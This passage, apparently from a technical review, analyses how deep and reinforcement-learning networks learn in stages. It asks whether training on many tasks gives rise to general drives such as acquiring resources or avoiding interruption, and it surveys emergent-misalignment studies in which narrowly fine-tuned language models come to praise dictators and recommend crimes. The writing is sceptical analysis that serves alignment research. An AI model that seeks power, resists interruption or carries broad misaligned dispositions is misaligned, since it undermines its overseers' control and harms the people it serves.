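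In tasks with many steps, the policy also affects which situations arise, so the training data shift as the policy changes. *From Ticks to Flows* (Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris, 2026) describes this shift as the main obstacle to a theory of deep reinforcement learning. It derives an equation for how the distribution of situations changes with each gradient step, but only for very wide networks treated as linear in their weights. This approximation corresponds to the lazy regime, so it leaves out the changes in the hidden layer that determine the order in which the network learns the modes.

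The other difference from supervised learning is the factor π(a|x). An action that the network takes once in 1,000 attempts, with an advantage of 0.4, contributes only 0.0004 to G. If the action's probability falls to zero, it contributes nothing, however large its advantage. A supervised network doesn't have this problem, because its training data contain the correct output whether or not the network would have produced it.

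### A general action against specialist actions

Suppose there are K tasks, each with its own input unit, and K + 1 actions. One general action gives a reward of 0.6 in every task. Each task also has a specialist action that gives a reward of 1 in that task and 0 in the others. The best policy always takes the current task's specialist action.

Under a uniform policy, the average reward is 1.6/(K + 1) in every task, which is 0.2 with seven tasks. The general action then has an advantage of 0.4, the correct specialist has 0.8, and each of the other six actions has −0.2. The correct specialist has the largest advantage in each task, but only the general action has a positive advantage in all seven.

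To find the modes, start with the table of rewards. As with the four living things, the squared singular values come from the similarities between columns. If every task has a weight of 1, the factor is 0.36K + 1. For any contrast between tasks, such as one task against another, it is 1. Next, subtract the average reward from every entry to get the advantages. Paying every action the same amount teaches a softmax policy nothing, and the subtraction removes exactly that part of the table. Since the average is the same in every task, the subtraction weakens only the shared mode. The squared strengths are then proportional to

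0.36K + 1 − 2.56K/(K + 1) for the shared mode, and 1 for each of the K − 1 task-specific modes.

The shared mode raises the general action and lowers all the specialists equally. The task-specific modes distinguish one specialist from another.

| Tasks | Squared strength of the shared mode | Its early growth rate, relative to a task-specific mode |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
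| 7 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 34 | 5.9 |

The shared mode is strongest only when there are at least seven tasks. If the reward for the general action is g instead of 0.6, the shared mode is strongest when K + 1 exceeds ((1 + g)/g)². That requires at least four tasks when g is 0.9 and at least 18 when g is 0.3. A behavior that helps only a little in each task can still form the strongest mode, but it has to help in many more tasks. This calculation doesn't show whether real training tasks have this structure.

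### Why the general action can delay better ones

The symmetry of the example makes it possible to follow training beyond the uniform policy. If each mode starts with its own hidden direction and the layers are balanced, the directions of the modes never change. Let a be the learned strength of the shared mode and b that of each task-specific mode. Then

τ da/dt = 2a √(K + 1) π_g (0.6 − V) and τ db/dt = 2b [π_s(1 − V) + π_w V],

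where π_g is the probability of the general action, π_s that of the correct specialist, and π_w that of any one wrong specialist. As before, t counts passes through all the tasks.

With seven tasks and starting strengths of 0.001, the shared mode's lead is too small to last. The general action never makes up more than about a quarter of the choices. The correct specialists reach half of the choices after about 28τ, and the general action declines once the average reward exceeds 0.6.

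With 20 tasks the outcome is different.

| Time | General action | Correct specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 35τ | 50% | 2.6% |
| 38τ | 99% | 0.05% |
| 58τ | 99.9% | 0.005% |
| 214τ | 99.99% | 0.0005% |

When the general action takes over, the task-specific modes have reached a strength of only about 0.03, which makes the correct specialist just 3 percent more likely than a wrong one. The correct specialist still has an advantage of 0.4, but the network almost never chooses it. Its probability also keeps falling. Most alternatives to the general action earn no reward, so the policy gradient raises the general action's probability relative to all of them together, and the correct specialist loses probability along with the wrong ones.

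A network that could choose only among the 20 specialists would have a 50 percent chance of choosing the correct one after about 65τ. In the network that also has the general action, the correct specialist's probability at that time is about 1 in 27,000. The equations use the exact average gradient, so they include the specialist's tiny contribution. At that probability, an algorithm that learns from samples would have less than a 4 percent chance of trying the correct specialist even once in 1,000 attempts at the task, and it can't learn that the specialist earns more reward without trying it.

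This delay requires depth. In a one-matrix network with one-hot inputs, each task has its own weights, so learning the general action in one task doesn't raise its score in the others. From a uniform policy, the correct specialist has the largest advantage in its task, so its score rises fastest and stays above the general action's throughout. With 20 tasks, the correct specialist reaches a probability of one half within 30τ. The two-matrix network instead learns to choose the general action before it learns which specialist belongs to which task.

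More exploration reduces the problem but can keep the network from reaching the best policy. Suppose the network learns from actions chosen uniformly at random, using the REINFORCE update without correcting for the difference between their probabilities and those of its own policy. A specialist then still affects the weights even when its probability under the policy is nearly zero. But this procedure makes the policy's probabilities proportional to the rewards, so the policy would settle at 62.5 percent for the correct specialist and 37.5 percent for the general action. To reach the best policy, the algorithm would have to correct for the random choices or reduce exploration after finding the specialists.

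In the 20-task example, the exact gradient always favors the specialists a little, but in other tasks it can point away from the best policy. In *A Study of Policy Gradient on a Class of Exactly Solvable Models*, McCracken, Daniels and colleagues (2020) analyzed an agent on a line of ten positions. The agent can move left or right but doesn't know where it is. It loses 1 point per step and gains 9 only if it reaches the right end. If it starts next to the left end, always moving right scores 2 points more than always moving left. But a random walk from there usually ends quickly on the left, and moving right slightly more often mostly makes the walk longer, which loses points. They found that an agent that starts in any of the three positions nearest the left end, and begins learning from a random policy, isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy. This kind of trap doesn't occur when a deep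 linear network is trained on squared error.

### Tasks that compete for the same weights

A preference for one action in every situation can also slow learning without depth. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, solved a case with two tasks and two actions, where action 1 is correct in the first task and action 2 in the second. The policy has separate weights for each task, plus bias terms that favor the same action in both. If J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of a correct choice in the two tasks, then, with suitable units of time,

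dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂),

and the equation for J₂ is the same with the two swapped. The first term is what the task learns from its own rewards. The second is the harm from the other task's effect on the shared bias.

Suppose the network is right 10 percent of the time in the first task and 30 percent in the second. The equations give a rate of change of about −0.003 for the first and +0.07 for the second, so the network gets worse at the first task while it learns the second. By the time it has mastered the second, it rarely takes the correct action in the first, so learning nearly stops for a while near a saddle.

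Schaul and colleagues found that these plateaus require both interference through shared weights and training data that depends on performance. In their policy-gradient model, the learning signal for a task is proportional to u(1 − u), where u is the probability of the correct action, so it vanishes at both u = 0 and u = 1. With supervised learning, the signal is 1 − u, which is largest when the network is always wrong, and the plateaus disappear. They also disappear with uniform exploration. If each task has separate weights, saddles still exist, but training seldom passes close to them. In simulations that started from low performance, about 20 percent of the ordinary policy-gradient runs went through a very flat plateau.

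With eight tasks, the network typically learned a few at first and then the rest one at a time. Each plateau lasted much longer than the one before, because the network had got worse at the tasks it hadn't yet learned while it improved on the others.

The learning curves resemble those of deep linear networks. Schaul and colleagues make this comparison themselves, but they call their explanation of the resemblance speculative and note that the causes differ. In the supervised linear network, the data don't become less informative when performance is low, and it isn't clear that learning one mode undoes progress on another. Modes start slowly in that network because its layers multiply each other, whereas tasks learned from reward start slowly because the network seldom takes the correct action. A deep policy network can have both problems. Uniform exploration would then remove only the second,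 so some plateaus could remain.

### Plateaus with only one thing to learn

Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, solved a model with a single list of weights and no hidden layer. In each episode the learner chooses between two actions T times, and a fixed "teacher" with its own list of weights determines which choices are correct. The learner is never told which choices are correct, and in the basic version it receives a reward only if all T are.

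The expected reward stays near zero for a long time and then rises rapidly. With 12 choices per episode, a learner that guesses at random earns a reward in only one episode in 4,096. The rate at which its weights align with the teacher's contains the factor P¹¹, where P is the probability that a single choice is correct. This factor is about 640 times larger at P = 0.9 than at P = 0.5, so learning becomes much faster after a little progress. The initial plateau gets longer as the number of choices increases, and the same learner has no plateau when trained on correct answers.

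There is only one pattern to learn here, so a plateau and a jump in reward can result from scarce rewards alone. They do not show that an agent has moved from a strong mode to a weaker one.

Two obvious ways to shorten the plateau have drawbacks. Penalizing failed episodes gives the learner a signal from the start, but too large a penalty can create a second stable outcome with poor performance. In one version with 13 choices, random starting weights usually led to this worse outcome over a range of penalties. Rewarding episodes in which only some choices are correct also speeds up early learning, but it reinforces the mistakes in those episodes and lowers final accuracy.

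Patel and colleagues found the second effect in a modified version of the video game *Bossfight*, where an agent dodges projectiles. Agents trained with four lives learned faster than agents trained with one, but the one-life agents eventually played better. In the game, unlike in the mathematical model, the agent's choices affect what it sees next, so the result is some evidence that the effect holds without this simplification.

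Many reinforcement-learning systems also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed temporal-difference learning, the standard way to learn one. This method compares the estimate for one situation with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation, and adjusts the weights to reduce the gap. Their model has no depth, because the value is a weighted sum of fixed features, and learning does not affect the data, because the policy is fixed.

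The error still plateaus, but because of noise rather than saddles. Even when every value estimate is correct, the next situation varies from one episode to another, so the gap between an estimate and its target is rarely zero and the weights keep fluctuating. The error levels off where this noise balances further learning. Bordelon and colleagues show that lowering the learning rate over time reduces the error at the plateau, whereas it would only slow a network's escape from a saddle. Learning speed depends on how well the features match the value function, much as it depends on the kernel in a lazy network.

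### From "up or left" to "straight to the goal"

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of stages in a deep network trained by policy gradient. It uses a small maze-like game in which a simulated mouse must reach a piece of cheese on a 13 × 13 grid. The border cells are walls, leaving 11 × 11 open cells. The mouse moves one cell at a time and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the cheese, multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step after the first. A network with 15 convolutional layers takes the whole grid as input and selects the moves. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE without a baseline.

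A mixing parameter α controls where the cheese appears. With probability α, the cheese is equally likely to be in any open cell. Otherwise it is in the top-left corner. For intermediate values of α, the network usually passed through these phases:

1. It moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the mouse and the cheese are.
2. It heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lies on a shortest path there.
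3. It goes straight to the cheese, wherever it is.

The policy stayed nearly constant for long periods and changed quickly between them. The phases depended on the mixture of tasks. With α = 0, training never rewards the network for going anywhere but the corner. The phases that favor the corner do not occur with α = 1.

The first phase makes sense as an average over situations. At α = 0.6, moving up or left brings the mouse closer to the cheese from about 64 percent of random starting positions, while moving down or right does so from about 27 percent. A network that ignores its input therefore does best by moving up or left, just as the supervised networks in earlier sections did best by giving the average answer.

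The first phase lasted longer when the discount factor γ was higher. A simple formula closely fitted the time of the move from phase 1 to phase 2 across the training runs. At α = 0.6, it gives about 740 gradient steps for γ = 0.97 and about 990 for γ = 0.98. A wandering path of 20 extra steps reduces the reward by 46 percent at γ = 0.97 but only 18 percent at γ = 0.99, so the network gains less by leaving the first phase when γ is higher. At γ = 0.99, networks with α = 0.6 or 0.7 skipped the second phase.

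### Complexity in the grid experiment

Elliott and colleagues measured the complexity of each policy with the local learning coefficient. This coefficient is based on the volume of nearby weight settings that perform almost as well as the current one. It measures how quickly that volume shrinks as the tolerance for worse performance decreases. If many nearby settings do equally well, the volume shrinks slowly, the coefficient is low and the policy counts as simple.

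They estimated it for 25 networks trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

| Phase | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, up or left | 28.42 | 5.65 |
| 2, toward the corner | 126.17 | 47.04 |
| 3, straight to the cheese | 328.69 | 85.21 |

The coefficient rose sharply whenever the regret fell, where regret is the best possible average reward minus the network's average reward. Within phase 3, the coefficient declined gradually while the policy stayed almost the same. The network was apparently shifting to a simpler representation of the same behavior, a change that doesn't appear in the reward curve.

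Elliott and colleagues had predicted the rise from a theory of an idealized Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weight settings and updates it after each episode. For a group of similar solutions with regret R and coefficient λ, the learner's preference depends on

nR + λ log n,

where n is the number of episodes and a lower total is better. Early on, a simple policy can have the lower total despite its higher regret. As n grows, regret matters more, and the preference switches abruptly to a better but more complex policy. If two policies differ by 0.1 in regret and 200 in complexity, the switch comes after about 20,000 episodes. The proof requires that no possible episode earn more than the best policy's expected reward from the same start. A deterministic game such as this one meets that condition, provided the network can represent the best policy.

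The network in the experiment learned by gradient descent, not by Bayesian updating. Elliott and colleagues state that no one has yet characterized the precise relationship between the two, so the experiment supports the theory's qualitative prediction but does not show that the theory explains the training. The saddles in Schaul and colleagues' model could also produce plateaus followed by rapid improvement, though that model makes no prediction about the coefficient.

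The experiment also cannot show whether the network learned "up or left" first because it is simple or because it earns reward in more situations than any other fixed behavior. Elliott and colleagues did not compute the modes of G, so they did not test the linear prediction either. They suggest that when a network is trained on many environments, a general habit such as acquiring resources might be simpler to represent than many tailored policies, and that the network could learn the habit instead even if it earned somewhat less reward. Their grid experiment involves only one kind of goal and does not test this idea.

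### Stages in other learners

Elliott and colleagues cite earlier reports of stages in deep reinforcement learning, including a study of how the program AlphaZero acquired chess knowledge. Schaul and colleagues suspect that some plateaus in Atari games have a similar cause to those in their model. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, an agent has to learn to avoid ghosts at some times and eat them at others. But Schaul and colleagues point out that many deep reinforcement-learning systems show no visible plateaus, even in complex environments. Averaging the learning curves of many runs can hide plateaus that occur at different times, and common training methods may prevent others.

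Animals that learn from reward can also go through stages. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) followed mice from their first attempts at a decision task until they were experts. The mice went through different sequences of strategies, and a mouse's early strategy determined the one it used weeks later. The researchers built a deep reinforcement-learning model with separate pathways for sensory and contextual information. According to the commentary *Dopamine as a teaching signal*, the model reproduced the variety of learning paths, and saddles in its weights created temporary plateaus between strategies.

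The mouse model is closer to the linear theory than the grid experiment is, because it explains the stages by saddles in a multilayer network. But it does not show that the mice learned the most widely useful strategy first. If they had all started from small, similar weights and followed the order of the modes, they should have taken similar paths, but they took different ones. Differences in their initial preferences or early rewards could explain this, since a head start can change which mode a network learns first and, in reward learning, which actions it later tries.

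## Does behavior rewarded across many tasks form one dominant shared mode?

Behavior that earns reward in many tasks forms a dominant shared mode if it is the same in all of them. If the tasks share a purpose but require different actions, the outputs may contain no shared mode, and the network would have to represent the purpose internally. Researchers have found internal directions that affect a language model's behavior in many domains, but the best-studied ones seem to come from earlier training on text, not from reward across tasks.

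### The argument for early general drives

The argument has three premises:

1. Some behaviors, such as gathering information, acquiring resources and avoiding interruption, help in many tasks.
2. A behavior that helps in many tasks has a large singular value.
3. Networks learn the modes with the largest singular values first.

The conclusion is that a network trained on many tasks will acquire these behaviors early, as general drives.

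Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make a closely related argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. As a rule of thumb, they expect that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. They note that many real-world tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. They compare this to how humans evolved a desire for social approval. Their argument does not use singular values, and it concerns which goals a policy learns, not the order in which it learns them.

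The usual support for the first premise is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. Ngo and colleagues summarize a formal version by Alexander Turner and others, which defines a state's power as the reward an agent can expect from that state onward, averaged over many reward functions. Turner's group proved that, in many environments, the optimal policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move toward high-power states. But these are separate policies, each optimal for its own reward. The theorem does not show that one network trained on all the rewards would represent the common tendency as a single mode.

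An earlier essay by Ngo, *AGI safety from first principles*, distinguishes seeking power as a means to other goals from seeking it for its own sake, and notes that seeking it for its own sake has received little attention. The argument from shared modes mainly concerns this second kind, because it predicts that power-seeking will persist where it serves no other goal.

The same essay limits the argument. In a passage quoted in *Commentary on AGI safety from first principles*, it says that convergent goals lead to dangerous influence-seeking only in agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from convergent goals, and which pursue those goals even to extreme outcomes. A network can have a strong mode without either trait. A commenter on the post *What goals will AIs have?* suggests that instrumental convergence may apply to goals about outcomes but not to virtues or habits.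 A mode in a policy is closer to a habit, since it links situations to actions without predicting what the actions will achieve. Another commenter suggests that training agents on tasks that require cooperation could teach them to value helping others. The argument therefore gives as much reason to expect benign general tendencies as dangerous ones.

### How similar do the tasks have to be?

Whether a behavior that helps in many tasks has a large singular value depends on how similar the tasks' correct outputs are. Suppose a network learns K tasks, each with its own input unit and a target output of length one, and the cosine of the angle between any two target outputs is ρ. This happens, for example, when every output is the sum of the same common part and a part of its own that is at right angles to all the other parts. The common part then makes up a fraction ρ of each output's squared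 length.

The singular values follow from the table of similarities, as they did for the four living things. If every task has a weight of 1, the squared singular value is

1 + (K − 1)ρ.

For any contrast between tasks, it is

1 − ρ.

With 100 tasks, this gives the following values.

| Similarity ρ | Singular value of the shared mode | Singular value of each contrast | Ratio | Shared mode's part of the total squared strength |
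|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 0.71 | 10 | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.95 | 3.5 | 10.9% |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.99 | 1.4 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0% |

At a similarity of 0.1, a two-matrix linear network that starts every mode at 0.001 half-learns the shared mode after 1.2τ and the contrasts after 3.6τ. At a similarity of 0.01, the times are 2.6τ and 3.5τ, and the contrasts are already 14 percent learned when the shared mode is half learned. Even with its clear lead at a similarity of 0.1, the shared mode accounts for only 11 percent of the finished network's squared output.

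Adding tasks increases the shared mode's lead. For K tasks with similarity ρ, the squared ratio of the shared mode's singular value to that of the contrasts is 1 + Kρ/(1 − ρ), so a faint similarity can produce a large lead if there are enough tasks. With 10,000 tasks and a similarity of 0.01, the shared singular value is about 10 times the others, although the shared mode still accounts for only about 1 percent of the squared output. A very large mixture of tasks could therefore produce a weak general tendency early in training.

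The argument is also weaker because real tasks come in families. Suppose 100 tasks form ten families of ten, with a similarity of 0.5 within a family and 0.01 between families. The squared singular values are then 6.4 for the mode shared by all tasks, 5.4 for the modes that distinguish families from one another, and 0.5 for the modes that distinguish tasks within a family. The fully shared mode grows only about 9 percent faster than the family modes. A network would therefore learn to behave differently in programming and trading tasks almost as soon as it learned anything common to both.

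These similarities describe outputs regardless of their purpose. A policy might acquire resources by buying shares in a trading task, mining ore in a strategy game and requesting more memory in a programming task. If these actions have no outputs in common, ρ is zero, and their shared purpose creates no shared mode. The general action in the previous section could form a shared mode because it was the same action in every task.

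Some useful behaviors take much the same form across tasks. A language model that uses software tools might begin many tasks with the same search command, so gathering information is a better candidate for a shared mode than acquiring resources. Avoiding interruption is a weaker candidate in most training, because a policy can learn it from reward only in tasks where interruptions occur and its actions affect them.

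### A strong mode with opposite actions

A large singular value doesn't guarantee that the tasks agree. Suppose that in half of 100 tasks it pays to ask the user a question before starting, because the request is ambiguous. In the other half it pays to answer at once. The correct outputs have a similarity of 0.1 within each half and −0.1 between the halves. If every task has a weight of 1, the squared singular value is now

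1 + 49(0.1) − 50(0.1) = 0.9.

If tasks in one half have a weight of 1 and tasks in the other have a weight of −1, it is

1 + 49(0.1) + 50(0.1) = 10.9.

The strongest mode is exactly as strong as it was when all the tasks agreed, and the network learns it just as early. But its weights on the tasks have opposite signs, so it isn't a shared mode and encodes a distinction between contexts rather than a general tendency to ask questions.

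The split need not be even. Reversing what one task requires changes the sign of that task's weight and leaves the squared singular value at 10.9. If 75 tasks require one behavior and 25 require the opposite, the strongest mode has 75 positive weights and 25 negative ones. These cases cannot be distinguished by their singular values alone.

The calculation assumes the network can distinguish the tasks from the start. If their inputs are similar, the network may first learn the average across tasks, as the shared pathway did earlier when tasks disagreed. With 75 tasks against 25, it would temporarily ask too many questions in the minority tasks.

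### Could the network share the purpose internally?

Defenders of the argument can reply that a network might represent a purpose once in its hidden layers and then translate it into different actions for different tasks. The network with routes between domains did something similar, since all its routes shared one hidden matrix while each domain had its own outputs.

A plain linear network doesn't develop such a code for unrelated outputs. After a balanced two-matrix network has been trained from small weights, its hidden layer contains the same modes as its outputs, but each mode's strength is the square root of its strength in the outputs. For 100 tasks with an output similarity of 0.1, the similarity between any two tasks in the hidden layer is only 0.024. If the output similarity is zero, the hidden similarity is also zero. Internal sharing therefore needs another source, such as tasks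 that become similar after a change of code, or a representation the network already has.

Learning to predict rewards can provide one. In an environment with a fixed policy, the value of each state is

V = Ψr,

where r lists the reward in each state and Ψ lists how often the agent can expect to visit each state in the future, with later visits discounted. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) analyzes a network that learns values for many randomly generated rewards. The proof holds the output weights fixed and shows that the singular vectors of Ψ are central to what the hidden representation learns, provided the random rewards are uncorrelated and equally variable. The rewards have nothing in common, but all the values depend on how the environment moves from state to state. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) studies the case where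 the tasks greatly outnumber the dimensions of the representation, and likewise concludes that extra prediction tasks bring useful information about the environment into it.

So tasks with unrelated rewards can lead to shared internal structure, but in this case the structure represents where states lead and doesn't make the network prefer any of them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) mentions that computer vision networks reliably learn edge detectors, which suggests that these are useful for many tasks. Edge detectors likewise don't give a network a drive to look for edges.

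Evidence for an internal drive would have to connect a shared representation to behavior. Researchers could look for a single internal direction that produces the behavior through different actions in many tasks. Removing this direction should reduce the behavior in all of those tasks, and strengthening it should increase the behavior even in new tasks where the behavior is not rewarded. To test whether reward across tasks created the direction, researchers could compare two training runs that give the behavior the same total reward, with one run spreading it over many tasks and the other concentrating it in one. If the argument is right, the behavior should spread further to new tasks after the many-task run.

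### Do gradients agree across tasks?

If many tasks pull the weights in a common direction, their gradients should have positive similarity. *MorphAct* (2026) measures this in a robot policy that learns 65 tasks from recorded actions. Gradients from two different tasks conflicted in about 48 percent of comparisons, close to the 50 percent expected of unrelated directions. Gradients from two batches of the same task conflicted in about 39 percent of comparisons in the vision-language part of the network and 43 percent in the part that produces actions. A training step for one task increased the loss on a median of 32 of the other 64 tasks.

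These results suggest that the tasks had little in common left to learn at that point in training, but they don't rule out an earlier shared mode. In the linear example with K equally similar tasks, once the network has learned only the shared mode, the remaining errors for any two tasks have a similarity of −1/(K − 1). For 65 tasks this is about −0.016, which would be hard to distinguish from no similarity. To find a shared mode, researchers would have to measure gradients from the start of training.

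In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters separately on mathematics, science, logic and programming. They used either reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from reward, or supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates given answers, and then compared the total weight changes. After supervised fine-tuning, the similarity between changes for different tasks was at least 0.1 in size and sometimes negative. After reinforcement learning, it was about 0.00001, roughly what one would expect from random directions among a billion weights.

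They attribute part of the difference to the way their algorithm calculates advantages. It samples G answers to each question and scores each answer relative to the group, so the advantages A₁, …, A_G sum to zero. If S_k is the direction in weight space that makes answer k more likely, and S̄ is the average of these directions, then the gradient is

(1/G) Σ A_k S_k = (1/G) Σ A_k (S_k − S̄).

Any direction that makes all the sampled answers more likely by the same amount cancels. But a shared mode could survive this step. If answers that begin by gathering information score above average in every task, their advantages are positive in every task, and the tasks' gradients can point the same way. Zhu and colleagues also argue that the remaining directions should be nearly at right angles because the algorithm samples answers to different tasks independently. But independent sampling only makes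 the random errors in two gradients unrelated, and the average gradients can still be similar. The measured similarity is therefore better evidence than this part of the theory.

A second test by the same group also suggests that most of the gains were specific to each task. They added the weight changes from all four tasks to one model, then left out one change at a time. Leaving out a task's change lowered accuracy on that task by an average of 7.1 points and raised accuracy on the others by 0.6 points. If one shared mode had produced most of the gains, the other three changes should have preserved most of the improvement on the omitted task.

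Yet tasks can affect each other even when their weight changes are at right angles. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the science score from 34.9 to 42.5 percent, and the average gain on untrained tasks was 2.3 points. Different weight changes can produce similar improvements in behavior. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) uses 105 tasks from chemistry and drug safety to argue that gradient similarity reveals how tasks are related only when they share training examples, which mathematics and programming questions don't.

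### What do low-dimensional updates show?

Several studies report that reinforcement learning changes a model mostly along a few directions. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) applies an SVD to the change in each weight matrix, keeps only the strongest component and rescales it to the size of the full change. According to a summary in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), a model with only these components of the change reasons about as well as the fully trained one. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports that the strongest component's share of the change grows early in training and is larger when developers train low-rank adapters instead of the full weights.

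*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that reinforcement learning changes relatively few weights but that the changes have more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank. Both findings can be true, because rank counts every pattern with nonzero strength, however weak. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 999 of 0.1 has full rank, but the first pattern accounts for 91 percent of its total squared strength.

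A dominant pattern in a weight change is also different from a mode shared across tasks. It links one pattern of hidden activity to another, and that link could serve a single task. Zhu and colleagues kept only the strongest pattern from each task's weight change and merged the results. The merged models retained about 95 to 97 percent of the performance of separately trained models, although programming accuracy in the smaller model fell almost to its level before training. The full weight changes for different tasks were nearly at right angles, so each task probably has its own dominant direction rather than sharing one.

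Reward isn't necessary for this low-dimensional structure either. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning makes simple, low-rank changes to two robot policies on four sets of tasks, but that a form of imitation learning produces a similar structure.

### Emergent misalignment as a shared mode

The clearest evidence for a shared internal direction comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a language model behave badly on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained models to write insecure code and the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broader misbehavior disappeared.

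*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces emergent misalignment to features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that match recognizable properties. Strengthening a "toxic persona" feature increased misalignment, and weakening it reduced misalignment. Misalignment also emerged when reasoning models learned from reward, so training other than supervised fine-tuning can activate these features too.

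Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the shared structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once with one that described the speaker as cautious, and used the difference in internal activity to find four main directions for each of four domains. The directions for different domains overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

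He then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad examples. The model never gave broadly misaligned answers, compared with 27.7 percent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5 percent when he removed random directions instead. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. But removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't distinguish a general disposition from the ability to represent a bad character.

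Separately trained models also changed in similar ways. Nadaf compared versions of a model trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and found a similarity of 0.90 between their internal shifts, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied the same three kinds of advice in a smaller model. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the model toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for every kind of advice. Restoring each model's top five heads to their original behavior reduced misaligned answers from 38.9 to 22.9 percent for medicine, 50.7 to 12.5 percent for finance, and 41.7 to 11.1 percent for sports. The test used only nine prompts, and all three models started from the same weights, which could explain the shared heads.

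Other results suggest that the structure is less unified. In models that process both images and text, *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) finds that ten directions contain about 60 to 70 percent of the information about misalignment. Ten directions are few for a large network, but more than a single mode. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable the phenomenon is. It finds that differences in response length largely explain why a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, and it finds only limited evidence that misalignment has stable internal signs.

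None of these experiments shows that reward across many tasks created the shared direction. In most of them, the bad examples came from a single domain, so the breadth must come from something the model had already learned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million documents from a public collection of training text for passages that activate the responsible features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Nadaf's directions also existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but he extracted them from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so he couldn't tell which earlier stage of training produced them.

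Most of the experiments score the harmfulness of individual answers, which is different from measuring a drive. A model that recommends reckless investments and praises dictators may be imitating a kind of character, and the scores don't show whether it would gather resources or resist interruption during a long task.

### Are broad solutions easier to learn than narrow ones?

A model trained on risky financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about finance, or it could become reckless in general. Both solutions fit the training data. In the linear theory, the broad solution would develop first if earlier training had given it a head start, even if its singular value was no larger than the narrow solution's.

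In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrower solution by changing how the learning rate varied during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, but found no run that behaved clearly better on other questions while fitting the advice at least as well. The small differences between runs shrank as they evaluated more answers, which suggests that the differences were mostly noise.

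This result is consistent with broad solutions being easier to learn, but it doesn't show that narrow ones are unstable or rare. All the runs used the same model and data, and nothing in the data penalized bad advice outside finance. Training on many tasks would usually include situations where a general tendency lowers the reward, so emergent misalignment experiments favor a broad solution more than such training usually would.

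In experiments with artificial tasks, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that misalignment in one domain spreads more to other domains when the model has already learned the task well. The paper suggests that well-learned tasks may depend on computations that several domains share.

Nadaf came closest to testing whether broader training data strengthens a shared mode. He kept the total amount of bad data fixed and either trained on a mixture of four domains or trained a separate adapter on each domain and added the adapters together. His main measure was the log-probability of prewritten misaligned answers, which rose by 128.2 units with the mixture and 115.6 with the combined adapters. A mixture of harmless data raised it by 115.2, so most of the increase came from fine-tuning on varied data of any kind.

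The remaining effect of about 13 units depended on the measure. When he also counted the change in the probability of good answers, the mixture did worse than the combined adapters, though still better than the harmless mixture. The model's own answers were inconclusive. They were misaligned 26.9 percent of the time after training on four domains and an average of 15.4 percent after training on one, but this difference was not statistically reliable. A mixture of only programming and finance reached 41.0 percent.

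## Does what is learned early stay in place?

In a deep linear network trained on complete data for long enough, the order of learning does not affect the final input-output map. Early learning can change the final map when later data allow several solutions, when the network is nonlinear, or when training ends or slows down too soon. Experiments have found lasting effects in each of these cases, but have also found that a higher learning rate or a different optimizer can remove much of the effect.

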